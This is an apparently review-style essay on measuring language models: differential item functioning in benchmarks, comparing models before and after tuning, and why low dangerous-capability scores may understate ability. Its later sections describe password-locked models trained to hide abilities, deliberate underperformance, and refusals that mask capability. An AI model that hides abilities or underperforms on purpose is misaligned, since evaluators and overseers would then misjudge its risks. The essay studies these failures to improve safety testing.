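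Stewart and colleagues have good evidence that HarmBench also measures more than one ability. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. Their best statistical model with a single ability gave the true outcomes an average probability of about 72%, while one with a separate ability for each of the three item types gave them about 77%. Both figures are geometric averages, which penalize confident mistakes. The abilities for direct and embedded requests had a correlation of 0.79, but their correlations with the copyright ability were only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a language model reproduces a copyrighted text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse.

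The drop from 13 flags to one is therefore what we would expect if most of the flags came from mixing different abilities. But finer matching can also hide real differences. Suppose one developer adds a filter that blocks long quotations. Its models will now pass more copyright items than other models with the same tendency to refuse, which is a real difference in how those items work. The filter also raises their copyright scores, so an evaluator who matches on that score will compare them with models that pass equally many copyright items for other reasons, and will miss the filter's effect. In the extreme case, matching on the item itself would make DIF impossible to find.

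The same thing could happen after fine-tuning. If a new answer format lowers performance on all the fraction problems equally, matching on a fractions score will hide the effect, while matching on the whole arithmetic test may reveal it. The evaluator should choose how finely to match based on which abilities the test is meant to separate, not on which version flags the fewest items. Stewart and colleagues caution that their result doesn't rule out real differences between the developers.

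Some of the 13 flags may also be due to poor matching, if the ability bands came from the single-ability model that allowed items to differ in discrimination. That model gave the hidden outcomes an average probability of only about 63%, compared with 72% for the simpler Rasch model. It can reproduce the Rasch model by making all the discriminations equal, so it must have fitted the data badly or learned too much of their noise.

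The audit also compared closed models with open ones and found impact without detectable DIF. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open ones 0.507, but none of the three ways of matching flagged any item.

### Near-ties between model families

Thirteen items out of 398 can change a model's score by at most 3.3 percentage points, so DIF on this scale matters mainly when two models have close scores. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied nearly tied models on five benchmarks, with results from at least 1,823 models on each. They sorted the models by name into five families, such as Llama and Qwen, and tested whether the order of nearly tied models would stay the same if the benchmark contained only items with little DIF between families.

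To avoid the problem of mixed tests, they didn't match on a single score. Their statistical model allowed for between 8 and 128 dimensions of ability, which it learned without knowing the families. It then estimated how much each family f still over- or underperformed on each item i, a quantity written δ. The DIF of an item was the gap between the most and least favoured families:

Dᵢ = (largest δ for item i) − (smallest δ for item i)

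Within each subject and difficulty level, they kept the half of the items with the smallest gaps, and they weighted the items so that the shortened test had the same mix as the original. They purified the selection over three rounds. To keep the choice of items independent of the models being compared, they split the accounts that had published the models into two halves, selected items using models from one half, and scored the models from the other.

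Any shorter test will reverse the ranking of some closely scored models by chance, so Zheng and Yang built 1,000 random tests of the same length and mix for comparison. They counted two models as nearly tied if they came from different families and accounts and their scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, full and low-DIF test | Nearly tied pairs | Pairs reversed on the low-DIF test | Pairs reversed on a typical random test |
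|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | .924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | .915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | .930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | .948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | .900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings barely changed, with correlations of .900 to .948. But in four of the benchmarks, 30.9% to 47.1% of nearly tied pairs switched places, compared with 11.4% to 25.2% on the random tests. If the original order of these pairs didn't predict their order on the low-DIF test at all, about 50% would switch. On MMLU-Pro, a lead of less than a point was therefore almost useless for predicting which model would score higher on the items with the least DIF between families.

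Differences between families explain only part of this effect. Nearly tied models from the same family also switched places more often than on the random tests, by 10.2 to 10.5 percentage points in those four benchmarks, so choosing low-DIF items evidently changes the test in some other way as well. The excess for pairs from different families was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers adjust for ability. With another method, the excess for pairs from different families was 7.5 to 23.1 points instead of 16.9 to 28.6.

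WinoGrande shows that DIF doesn't always affect the ranking. Its DIF was repeatable, since items favoured much the same families in both halves of the data. But removing the items with the most DIF reversed no more pairs than removing items at random. The advantages and disadvantages may largely cancel out in each model's total score.

The low-DIF order is not necessarily the correct one. Zheng and Yang don't claim that their shortened tests measure ability better, and an item may favour one family because that family really is better at something the benchmark should measure. Each family did better on the low-DIF version of some benchmarks and worse on others.

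They also looked for what the high-DIF items have in common. Two language models labelled 250 of these items and 250 matched controls for ten yes-or-no content features, such as reasoning about space or time, without being told which items were which. None of the features reliably separated the two sets. The items favour certain model families consistently enough to change the ranking of closely matched models, but the cause is still unknown.

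## Comparing a model before and after tuning, item by item

Zheng and Yang analyzed results others had already collected, so they couldn't rewrite an item or change a prompt to find out why an item favoured one family. An evaluator who has a model from before and after tuning can do both.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, both versions of the model answer the same items under every harness setting. The settings should separate the likely causes of a low score. A sensible set includes the prompt that produced the low score, the template from the tuning data, a prompt with the reasoning block already open, and a plain prompt after which the evaluator records the probability of each option. With 500 items and three runs of each of the first three settings, the evaluator collects 9,000 written answers, plus 1,000 sets of option probabilities from the fourth. The repeated runs help distinguish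 a lasting change on an item from a one-off error.

Public leaderboards are rarely crossed, and Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, shows what that costs. Bulut analyzed 166 public runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each of which combined a language model with a scaffold, and wrote the chance of solving a task as

ln(odds of success) = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty

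The pair effect covers whatever the model and scaffold don't explain separately. For example, one company's scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result (53%) and GPT-4o one of its worst (26%).

Across all the runs, models accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 38% and model-scaffold pairs for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. When a model and a scaffold appear only together, the results can't separate their effects, and the split depends mostly on the statistical model's starting assumptions. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold at least two models. Models then accounted for 81% of the variation, scaffolds for 14% and pairs for 5%, although with so few runs the scaffold share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. In simulated leaderboards, testing more of the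 possible pairs improved the estimates, while adding tasks helped little.

This problem is most extreme when a developer tests the untuned model with a plain prompt and the tuned model only in its own scaffold. The effects of tuning and of the scaffold then always occur together, so testing more items can't separate them.

### What each explanation predicts

Because both versions answer the same items under the same settings, any difficulty that they share cancels out. For item i under setting s, the change in the log-odds of a right answer is then

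change = A + H(s) + C(topic of i) + F(answer type of i) + remainder

A is the average change. H, C and F are departures from that average for particular harness settings, topics and answer types, respectively. A prompt that no longer suits the model should appear in H, lost knowledge of a topic in C, and a formatting fault in F.

The next table shows the patterns for an invented test of fractions and geometry. Half the questions on each topic ask for a written number and half ask for a letter.

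| Cause of the lower score (changes in percentage points) | Fractions, written | Fractions, letter | Geometry, written | Geometry, letter | Under a second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge of fractions | −30 | −30 | 0 | 0 | Same pattern |
| Unreadable written answers | −30 | 0 | −30 | 0 | Same pattern |
| Unsuitable first prompt | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | No loss |
| General loss of ability | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | Same pattern |

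Many benchmarks would fill only two of the four item columns. If every fraction question asked for a written number and every geometry question for a letter, the first two causes would produce the same result, −30 and 0. So the evaluator should ask at least some questions in both forms. The lettered form is easier because it allows guessing, but this matters little if the evaluator compares the two versions of the model rather than the two forms.

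*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* reports a case of the third pattern. When asked to reason through GSM8K problems without worked examples, instruction-tuned models did worse than their base models, by as much as 32.67% for Llama-3-70B. They matched or beat the base models only when the prompt included examples. Since a few examples can close the gap, lost arithmetic ability is a poor explanation for it.

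The patterns can also overlap. A model that no longer reasons before answering will fail mostly on problems with several steps. If those are mainly mathematics problems, the loss will appear in C, as if the model had forgotten mathematics. If the loss disappears in the setting with an open reasoning block, the model had failed to use the ability. The evaluator should therefore estimate C and F for each setting before averaging across settings.

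### The nearest published study

No published DIF study seems to compare tuned models with their own untuned versions. Existing studies compare developers, model families or languages, or compare people with chatbots. In one check, Zheng and Yang treated tuning as a nuisance and removed models whose names marked them as merged, preference-tuned or otherwise adapted.

The closest work is *SkillEval*, by Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026). They used a language model to list the skills that each of 9,523 benchmark questions requires, grouped these into 100 skills, and estimated how well 3,811 models had mastered each one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pool included 81 base models together with their instruction-tuned versions. Average mastery was at least slightly higher after tuning for 38 skills and lower for 36. After a correction for testing 100 skills, 14 differences were significant. Eleven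 were gains, mostly in following instructions, and the three losses were no larger than 0.06.

This is a good way to look for losses that cluster by content, and it uses matched pairs, which few studies do. But it measures impact, not DIF. The statistical model gives each question one set of difficulties for all models, so it assumes that tuning doesn't change how the questions work. If tuning made a group of questions harder to answer in the required format, the analysis would record lower mastery of whatever skills those questions involve. The study also doesn't vary the harness, so it can't show which of the losses a different prompt would have removed.

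### A loss that every item shares

The average change, A, is the hardest part to interpret. The following illustrative numbers are calculated from the Rasch model for a language model with an ability of θ = 1. They are in logits, the unit of the ability scale. A change of one logit multiplies or divides the odds of a right answer by about 2.7.

| Chance of a right answer | Easy item (b = −1) | Medium item (b = 0) | Hard item (b = 1) |
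|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Ability falls by one logit | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Every item becomes one logit harder to answer | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 40% of answers are unreadable, at random | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

In the Rasch formula, losing one logit of ability has the same effect on a model's results as an elicitation fault that makes every item one logit harder, because (θ − 1) − b = θ − (b + 1). Testing more items or more models wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict the same results for all of them.

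Software for item response models still returns an answer, because it fixes the scale by convention. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, do this by pulling the average ability of their models towards 0 and the standard deviation towards 1. This is harmless for models in a single group, but it can determine the result of a comparison between tuned and untuned models. The whole change appears as a change in difficulty if the evaluator sets the average ability of both groups to 0, and as a loss of ability if the evaluator holds the difficulties fixed.

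DIF analysis can't settle the matter either, because no item changed more than the rest. A shift of one logit is also realistic. In the translated tests that Dhar and colleagues studied, difficulty shifted by an average of 1.14 logits on the mathematics problems and 1.50 on MMLU, even after they corrected for shifts in the anchor items.

### Random failures put a ceiling on the score

In the last row of the table, 40% of answers are unreadable whatever the question, so every chance of success is multiplied by 0.6. The easy item loses 35 percentage points, the medium one 29 and the hard one 20, whereas the easy item loses the least under a one-logit loss of ability. The random failures make the three items about 1.9, 1.2 and 0.8 logits harder, so a DIF analysis with enough data would show that easy items had become unusually hard for the tuned model.

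The chance of success also gets a ceiling. Even a model that always works out the right answer can score only 60%. Barton and Lord (1981) added such a ceiling to item response models to allow for careless mistakes by able examinees. In the form that Land and Bikel use, the chance of success is

P(correct) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

where c is the lowest chance of success, usually from guessing, and d is the highest. In the illustration, c is 0 and d falls from 1 to 0.6. On a four-option test the floor would fall too, from 0.25 to 0.15. A model that knows nothing can still guess, so scores well below 25% on the hardest items suggest that some answers are missing or unreadable, unless a tempting wrong option explains them.

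A ceiling can have other causes, such as a wrong answer key, which makes even the strongest models appear to fail. Land and Bikel used ceilings to find questions with wrong keys. They ranked questions by how suspicious they looked, using results from 114 models on seven benchmarks. Another language model, whose judgments served as the reference, found that 95% of the top 200 were mislabelled. This cause is easy to rule out in a before-and-after comparison because a wrong key affects both versions.

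Their results also suggest caution in estimating a separate ceiling for every item. Of 19,164 items, 12,357 had an estimated ceiling above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001, and starting the calculation from different values could give a different solution for the same item. If a parser fails at random, the evaluator needs only one ceiling for each model version and setting, shared by all items, which should be much easier to estimate.

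Refusing 40% of questions at random, giving up on them, or answering them unreadably would all produce the same ceiling, so someone still has to check the saved outputs to find the cause. The failures also have to be random. Suppose harder problems lead to longer answers, which the length cap cuts off more often. If the harness couldn't read 17% of answers to the easy item, 32% to the medium one and 46% to the hard one, the chances of success would be 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, the same as if the model had lost one logit of ability. A loss without a ceiling therefore doesn't prove that the harness read the answers properly, and the evaluator should check how the share of unreadable answers changes with difficulty.

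### Anchors from outside the test

To divide the average change between ability and elicitation, the evaluator needs an anchor, which is a measure of ability that the suspected fault could not have affected. If a model's estimated ability falls by 1 logit on written answers but by only 0.2 logits on the anchor, then the other 0.8 logits of the loss come from elicitation, as long as the anchor's assumptions hold.

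Option-scored items are the simplest anchor because they need no parser and the model doesn't have to write anything. But the evaluator has to assume that tuning changes how the model ranks the options only if it changes what the model knows. Verma's results showed that this assumption can fail badly when the evaluator combines option scoring with a chat template. The evaluator also has to assume that choosing an option draws on the same ability as writing the answer, which is plausible for facts but doubtful for a problem that needs a page of working. The anchor is much stronger if the evaluator scores the same questions both by option and by written answer, which Shi and colleagues did not do.

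An evaluator who forces reasoning assumes that opening the reasoning block makes the model use its usual method without giving it any other help. The evaluator has to open the block for both versions, since the untuned model, like Sheikh's base model, may not always reason by itself. If forced reasoning restores the old score, the model had kept the ability, but if it doesn't, the ability may still be there, as it was in Sheikh's drilled model.

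A recovery test assumes that the brief retraining was too short, or too unrelated to the skill, to teach it. Besides measuring how much of the ability returns with the recovery fraction R_k, the evaluator can give the retrained model the whole test again and compare its answers with the original model's, item by item. If tuning only suppressed the ability, the retrained model should mostly solve and fail the same items as the original. If the retraining taught new material, the gains are more likely to be concentrated on the topics it covered. This check is weaker than a comparison with a model that never had the skill, but it takes almost no extra work once the retrained model exists.

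An anchor also needs enough items. With 100 written and 100 anchor items of the difficulties in the illustration, the difference between the two losses has a standard error of about 0.46 logits, even if the evaluator knows every item's difficulty exactly. A true difference of one logit would then be just over two standard errors. With 500 items of each kind, the standard error falls to about 0.2 logits.

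### Who counts as an examinee?

DIF is a difference between groups, and one tuned model is not a group. An evaluator could try to make one out of 20 checkpoints from the same training run, but they would mostly repeat one another. If n examinees all have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, 20 checkpoints are worth about 1.1 independent models.

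Repeating the tuning with several random seeds shows whether the same recipe would hurt performance on the same items again. Testing with several prompts shows how much the damage depends on the prompt. Neither shows how tuned models in general respond to an item. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) counts models, prompts and runs as "respondents", which may be reasonable in a search for faulty questions. In a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, counting them this way would make a small group of models look like a large one.

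Even big public pools contain many related models. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, used 1,000 models from a leaderboard, but found only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of model family and size. If each combination had 20 members that correlated with each other at 0.5, the 1,000 models would provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. Paquin and Jain consider the repetition harmless for estimating items, and difficulties from two random halves of their pool had a correlation of 0.992. But the two halves contain closely related models, so their agreement is weaker evidence about how the items would work for a different mix of families. Zheng and Yang reduced the problem by keeping one model for each combination of publishing account and family, which left only 204 to 673 models per benchmark for their rankings.

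Land and Bikel dropped models until no two had answers with a correlation of 0.8 or more. This is a good rule for estimating difficulty, but applying it to tuned and untuned versions would probably remove many of the pairs needed for the comparison. A better rule here would allow close resemblance within a pair but not between pairs.

### Estimating items from a few models

Small pools also make it hard to estimate how difficult each item is. Suppose ten independent models each have an 88% chance of solving an item. The chance that all ten solve it is about 28%, and if they do, the results set no upper limit on how easy the item is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) makes the related point that a small sample limits how much the responses to an item can vary.

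*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares four estimation methods on data simulated under 18,000 conditions, using abilities and item parameters from six language-model benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when the set of models was small or had an unusual spread of ability. Bulut reports that 30 models were too few in their simulations to recover the item parameters well. Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether the method recovers the values they put in. An evaluator looking for DIF could add a known shift to a few simulated items and see how often the analysis finds it.

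Stewart and colleagues, who compared only 32 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that models from the same developer share training methods and so are not independent examinees. They chose simple DIF tests because separate item estimates, the choice of anchors and the usual measures of uncertainty may not be adequate for groups this small. They cite a list of eight open problems in benchmark measurement by Botter (2026), a co-author of the paper, and say that the simpler tests have the same difficulties. In their view, predicting hidden results well does not show that a statistical model estimates its items correctly.

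Matched pairs make better use of a small pool. For each item, the evaluator counts how many pairs went from right to wrong after tuning and how many did the reverse. Suppose 30 of 81 pairs changed on one item, and tuning had no overall effect on ability. A split of 22 to 8 would be significant if this were the only item tested (p ≈ 0.016). With a correction for 100 items, the split would have to be at least 25 to 5. It therefore makes sense to choose a few topics and answer types in advance and test those before looking at single items.

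An evaluator with only one pair of models, tuned and untuned, can treat the items as the sample. The evaluator first estimates the items' difficulties from a large pool of other models and holds them fixed, then estimates each version's ability separately for each topic and answer type. Land and Bikel used this approach to see where individual models did better or worse than their own average. Models trained to score replies did relatively well on tests of which reply people prefer and relatively badly on factual questions, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 logits. The method could show that a tuned model's performance fell more on fraction problems than on geometry problems. That conclusion would apply only to that model, which is often all the developer needs. It also assumes that the difficulties from the pool apply to the untuned version too.

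### Publishing results for each item

None of this is possible with two average scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the result for every item alongside the total. To show that this is feasible, it introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. OpenEval stores the original question separately from the input the model received, and also records the model's settings, response and scores. These records contain most of what a crossed comparison needs, although individual datasets in the collection cover only 11 to 252 models.

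Item-level files also let other people catch mistakes. Bulut could check the reported score against the file for 41 of the SWE-bench runs, and two did not match. One run reported a score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unsolved.

Pass/fail scores alone don't show why a model failed an item. The SWE-bench leaderboard, for example, counts a task as unsolved if the run produced no code change, so a failure can mean a wrong answer or no answer. For a before-and-after comparison, the record should also include the raw output, whether the extractor found an answer, and why the output ended. Developers would need to publish these records for both the untuned and tuned models.

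The main objections are that publishing takes work and that test questions may end up in training data. The paper considers both manageable compared with the harm of basing decisions on poor evidence. Leaked questions would be especially harmful here, because a model tuned on them would show gains that look like DIF in its favour. An evaluator could avoid most of that risk by replacing each question with a code number and publishing only its topic and answer type, the harness setting, the grade and whether the answer was readable. Other researchers could then estimate H, C and F, but they would have to trust the evaluator's labels.

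## What a low score on a dangerous-capability test can show

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could give someone serious help in causing large-scale harm. Misreading a drop in one of these scores can do far more damage than misreading a drop in an arithmetic score, which usually wastes some of the developer's time and money. The framework behind Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cybersecurity; research on machine learning itself; and harmful manipulation. Developers set thresholds in areas like these, and if a model reaches one, they add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release.

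The two possible errors have very different costs. A developer who treats a harmless model as dangerous pays for precautions it didn't need. One who treats a dangerous model as harmless may contribute to harm that nobody can undo, and can't recall the weights once other people have downloaded them. Let D be the cost of unnecessary precautions, L the cost of an undetected danger, and p the probability that the model has the ability despite its low score. Precautions are worthwhile if

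p > D / (D + L)

If L is 99 times D, the precautions are worthwhile for any p above 1%. Suppose an evaluator gave the model a 20% chance of having the ability before the test, and the test would reveal the ability 90% of the time if the model had it. After a low score, p is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.8), or about 2.4%, so the precautions are still worthwhile. If the test would reveal the ability 98% of the time, p falls to 0.5% and they aren't. The right decision after a low score can therefore depend on how often elicitation fails.

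### From a low score to a claim of safety

The argument that a model with a low score is safe needs three premises:

1. The test covers the danger, so a model that could do the harm would be able to pass it.
2. The evaluator put at least as much effort into elicitation as a misuser could.
3. The effort worked, so no other method at the same cost would have produced a much higher score.

If all three are true, the ability is either absent or out of the misuser's reach. In the earlier notation, C(m, s) is the least effort any method needs to bring model m to score s, and the evaluator wants to show that this exceeds the effort available to the misuser. But the evaluator has seen only certain methods fail. If an easy method exists that nobody on the team tried, C(m, s) may be small even though the team put in a lot of effort.

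| Reason for the low score | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| The test asks short questions, but the harm would come from weeks of assisted work | The test covers the danger |
| Misusers can retrain the model and recover an ability that safety tuning suppressed | The evaluator's effort matched theirs |
| Better tools appear after the release | The evaluator's effort matched theirs |
| The harness can't read the answers | The effort worked |
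| The prompt or scaffold doesn't suit the model | The effort worked |
| The model refuses, or leaves out part of the answer as a precaution | The effort worked |

Software around the model can also lower its score. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), the safeguards on the previous version, Fable 5.1, lowered its score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. paddo also writes that a classifier had been passing the hardest tasks given to an earlier Fable to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. An outside evaluator who tested only the public product would have measured a mixture of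 two models, which is a fair test of the product but poor evidence about what someone could do with the weights.

### Refusals scored as inability

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so the questions in a dangerous-capability test are the ones a model is most likely to refuse. A harness that scores refusals as zero therefore makes good safety training look like a lack of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, gives two scores for each of four biology tests, one that counts refusals as wrong and one that counts them as right.

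| Test | Questions | Refusals wrong | Refusals right | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit lab knowledge | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

These bounds are calculated the same way as those for unreadable answers, but for refusals. Which bound is used changes the verdict only on the tacit-knowledge test. On published protocols, even the higher score is below the threshold, so refusals can't explain the low score, though another elicitation failure might.

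SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, instead leaves out the questions that a model refuses. The two tacit-knowledge scores correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals or partial answers out of 60, so leaving those 16 out would give 38/44, or 86%. Like dropping unreadable answers, this assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions left out. Counting refusals as right avoids that assumption but makes a more cautious model look more capable, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI attributes very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to its safety training. The score that counts refusals as right is therefore useful for deciding whether to add safeguards, but it is a misleading measure of progress from one model to the next.

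A more direct remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to comply with requests it would normally refuse. This doesn't always raise the score. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, where the threshold was 0.60, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test of predicting which animal cells a set of coronaviruses could enter, the helpful-only version scored higher, at 0.45 compared with 0.42 for Astra. Removing refusals takes extra or different training, which can also change the model in other ways, so it makes sense to test both versions and use the higher score.

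Anthropic took several scores in its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. It had found that red teaming (in which testers try to get dangerous help from the model), trials with human participants and some automated tests were prone to "refusal-based underperformance". Even the helpful-only snapshot sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

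Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't replace scarce weapons experts, partly because the model shows poor judgment and is badly calibrated. For example, it reassures users about real obstacles. But Anthropic also writes that some of these weaknesses may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version that the red team used. The weaknesses appeared in the final model too, so the conclusion may well be right, but some of the evidence for it could be a side effect of the elicitation method.

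It helps to report inability and refusal separately, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run an influence campaign on its own, and the fully trained model refused to try. If a later helpful-only version passes the test, readers will know that refusals are the only remaining protection.

### Models with a known hidden ability

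To find out how often elicitation works, an evaluator needs a model that is known to have an ability it doesn't show. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, training each one to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming version, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write code like a 1-billion-parameter model unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to recover the strong answers without the password. Because the password revealed the model's full ability, they could measure how much of it each method missed.

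They used four main tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering MMLU questions. The first method was to fine-tune the locked model on good solutions, with many passes over the same examples. On the three tasks that require longer answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest this is because a whole solution carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize.

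Training on the demonstrations also restored ability on problems unlike them. Training on one area of mathematics fully restored ability in the others, and training on one group of MMLU subjects often restored ability in other groups, even when each group had its own password. This is useful for safety testing because an evaluator may have good demonstrations for only part of a dangerous subject.

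Poor demonstrations worked much less well. When the examples came from Llama-7B, an older model, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below their hidden level, no matter how many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to elicit dangerous abilities. If a model is better than everyone available to demonstrate the task, imitation may bring out only part of what it can do. Even with good demonstrations, the models that explained code errors stayed well below their hidden level, probably because reinforcement learning had raised that level beyond what imitation could reach.

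For cases without good demonstrations, the researchers tried reinforcement learning. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of training, each time making 640 attempts and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the ability to program and to explain errors. It did much worse on mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that solved very few problems, which left few successes to reinforce. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will produce about six successes in 640, but one that succeeds on one attempt in 100,000 has a 99% chance of producing none.

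Evaluators can also use the experiment to check their own elicitation methods. They can lock copies of a model, apply the planned elicitation at the planned budget, and count how often it recovers the hidden ability. In the earlier illustration, the decision depended on whether the test reveals the ability 90% or 98% of the time. If elicitation worked on 20 out of 20 independent locked models, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would still be about 14%. Lowering that limit to 2% would take about 149 successes in a row.

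Even then, the rate would apply only to locked models, whose strong behaviour is probably easier to elicit than in natural cases. The researchers had trained that behaviour into them for the same task, which may have made it easier to bring out again. They had also trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so it always made a real attempt that reinforcement learning could build on. A tiny model trained to be locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as one locked afterwards.

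Later recovery tests partly address the worry that only deliberately hidden abilities return so quickly. Nobody had deliberately hidden the mathematical ability of Sheikh's drilled models, yet five updates restored almost all of it. However, both studies restored performance that someone had already observed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) points out that evaluators can't build this kind of test for an ability that nobody has yet elicited.

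### A game of chess in two formats

Fine-tuning can also fall short because of the format of the examples. In *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), Chapman asked GPT-3.5, an early chat model, for the next move from random points in several thousand chess games. Some prompts gave the game so far as a single block of standard chess notation. Others split the same moves into a conversation, with White's and Black's moves in alternating turns.

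Before any tuning, the model made illegal moves between about 5% and just over 25% of the time across the prompts that nearly always produced something in the form of a chess move. For each prompt format, Chapman then tuned a copy of the model on good moves. The differences among the single-block prompts largely disappeared, and the copies tuned on them often chose the same move. The copies tuned on split conversations still made clearly more illegal moves than the single-block copies. None of the tuned copies came close to the 0.1–0.25% illegal-move rate of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues text instead of holding a conversation.

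If an evaluator had tried only the split format, the score after fine-tuning would have looked like the limit of the model's chess ability, even though a simple change of layout would have revealed more. A low score after fine-tuning is therefore not an upper bound unless the evaluator has also tried other formats. This matters most if many people can fine-tune the model. If 20 outsiders each had an independent 10% chance of choosing a much better format than the evaluator's, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them would choose one.

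The original title made a broader claim than the results support. Fabien Roger, who also worked on the password-locked models, proposed the current one in a comment. He asked how many examples Chapman had used, whether Chapman had tried different learning rates, and whether each result came from a single run, because badly chosen settings had made fine-tuning fail in the password experiments. GPT-3.5 may also have seen so much chess in the standard notation that other formats were unusually hard for it. The much better score of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct doesn't show how well the chat model could play, because the two models were trained differently.

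Willison (2024) describes later experiments in which the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o, a newer chat model, to play almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The most effective changes were including three worked examples and having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing its own. These experiments used a different model, so they don't show that Chapman's tuned copies could have improved in the same way. But they are another case in which a chat format hid a good deal of skill, and here a better prompt was enough to bring it out.

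### Bounding misusers and bounding the model

Redwood Research distinguishes two reasons for eliciting an ability. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could achieve by prompting the model, giving it tools or retraining it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how capable the model itself might be in ordinary use, where inputs may bring out behaviour that the evaluation did not.

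For the human bound, the evaluator compares a red team with the people who might misuse the model. In Redwood Research's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors has more people and probably more skill than the lone terrorists it stands in for. This comparison is fairly simple while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can repeat the test whenever better methods appear. If the weights are public, the red team would have to stand in for everyone who might work on the model in the future, which no team can do.

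Testing by a strong red team doesn't guarantee an upper bound on how well a model will perform in deployment, because the model may do better there without anyone trying to get around its limits. For example, SWE-agent-LM-7B solved far more of the Django tasks in the scaffold it was built for than with a plain prompt, and anyone who installed it in the usual way would get the better results.

To argue that a helpful-only model shows its full ability, the developer first lists reasons it might underperform. The model might still have some harm aversion, meaning a reluctance to do dangerous tasks, after helpful-only training. It might imitate people, doing a task as a person would even when it could do better another way. It might also underperform deliberately, which a low score alone cannot rule out.

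The developer then argues that training has removed these behaviours or that they are unlikely. Redwood Research expects helpful-only training to remove most harm aversion, as long as it includes some dangerous tasks. That seems reasonable, but Anthropic saw refusals in its helpful-only model, so the removal can be incomplete.

If the developer instead fine-tunes the model on the dangerous task, the argument needs two more claims. The first is that the model underperforms on the training tasks as well as the test, because otherwise training has nothing to correct. The second is that performing better raises the model's training score. This second claim fails when the people who write or grade the examples can't tell what the model's best work would look like. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did,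 so training them to work like the experts might have made them worse. Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question".

### How developers and evaluators handle elicitation

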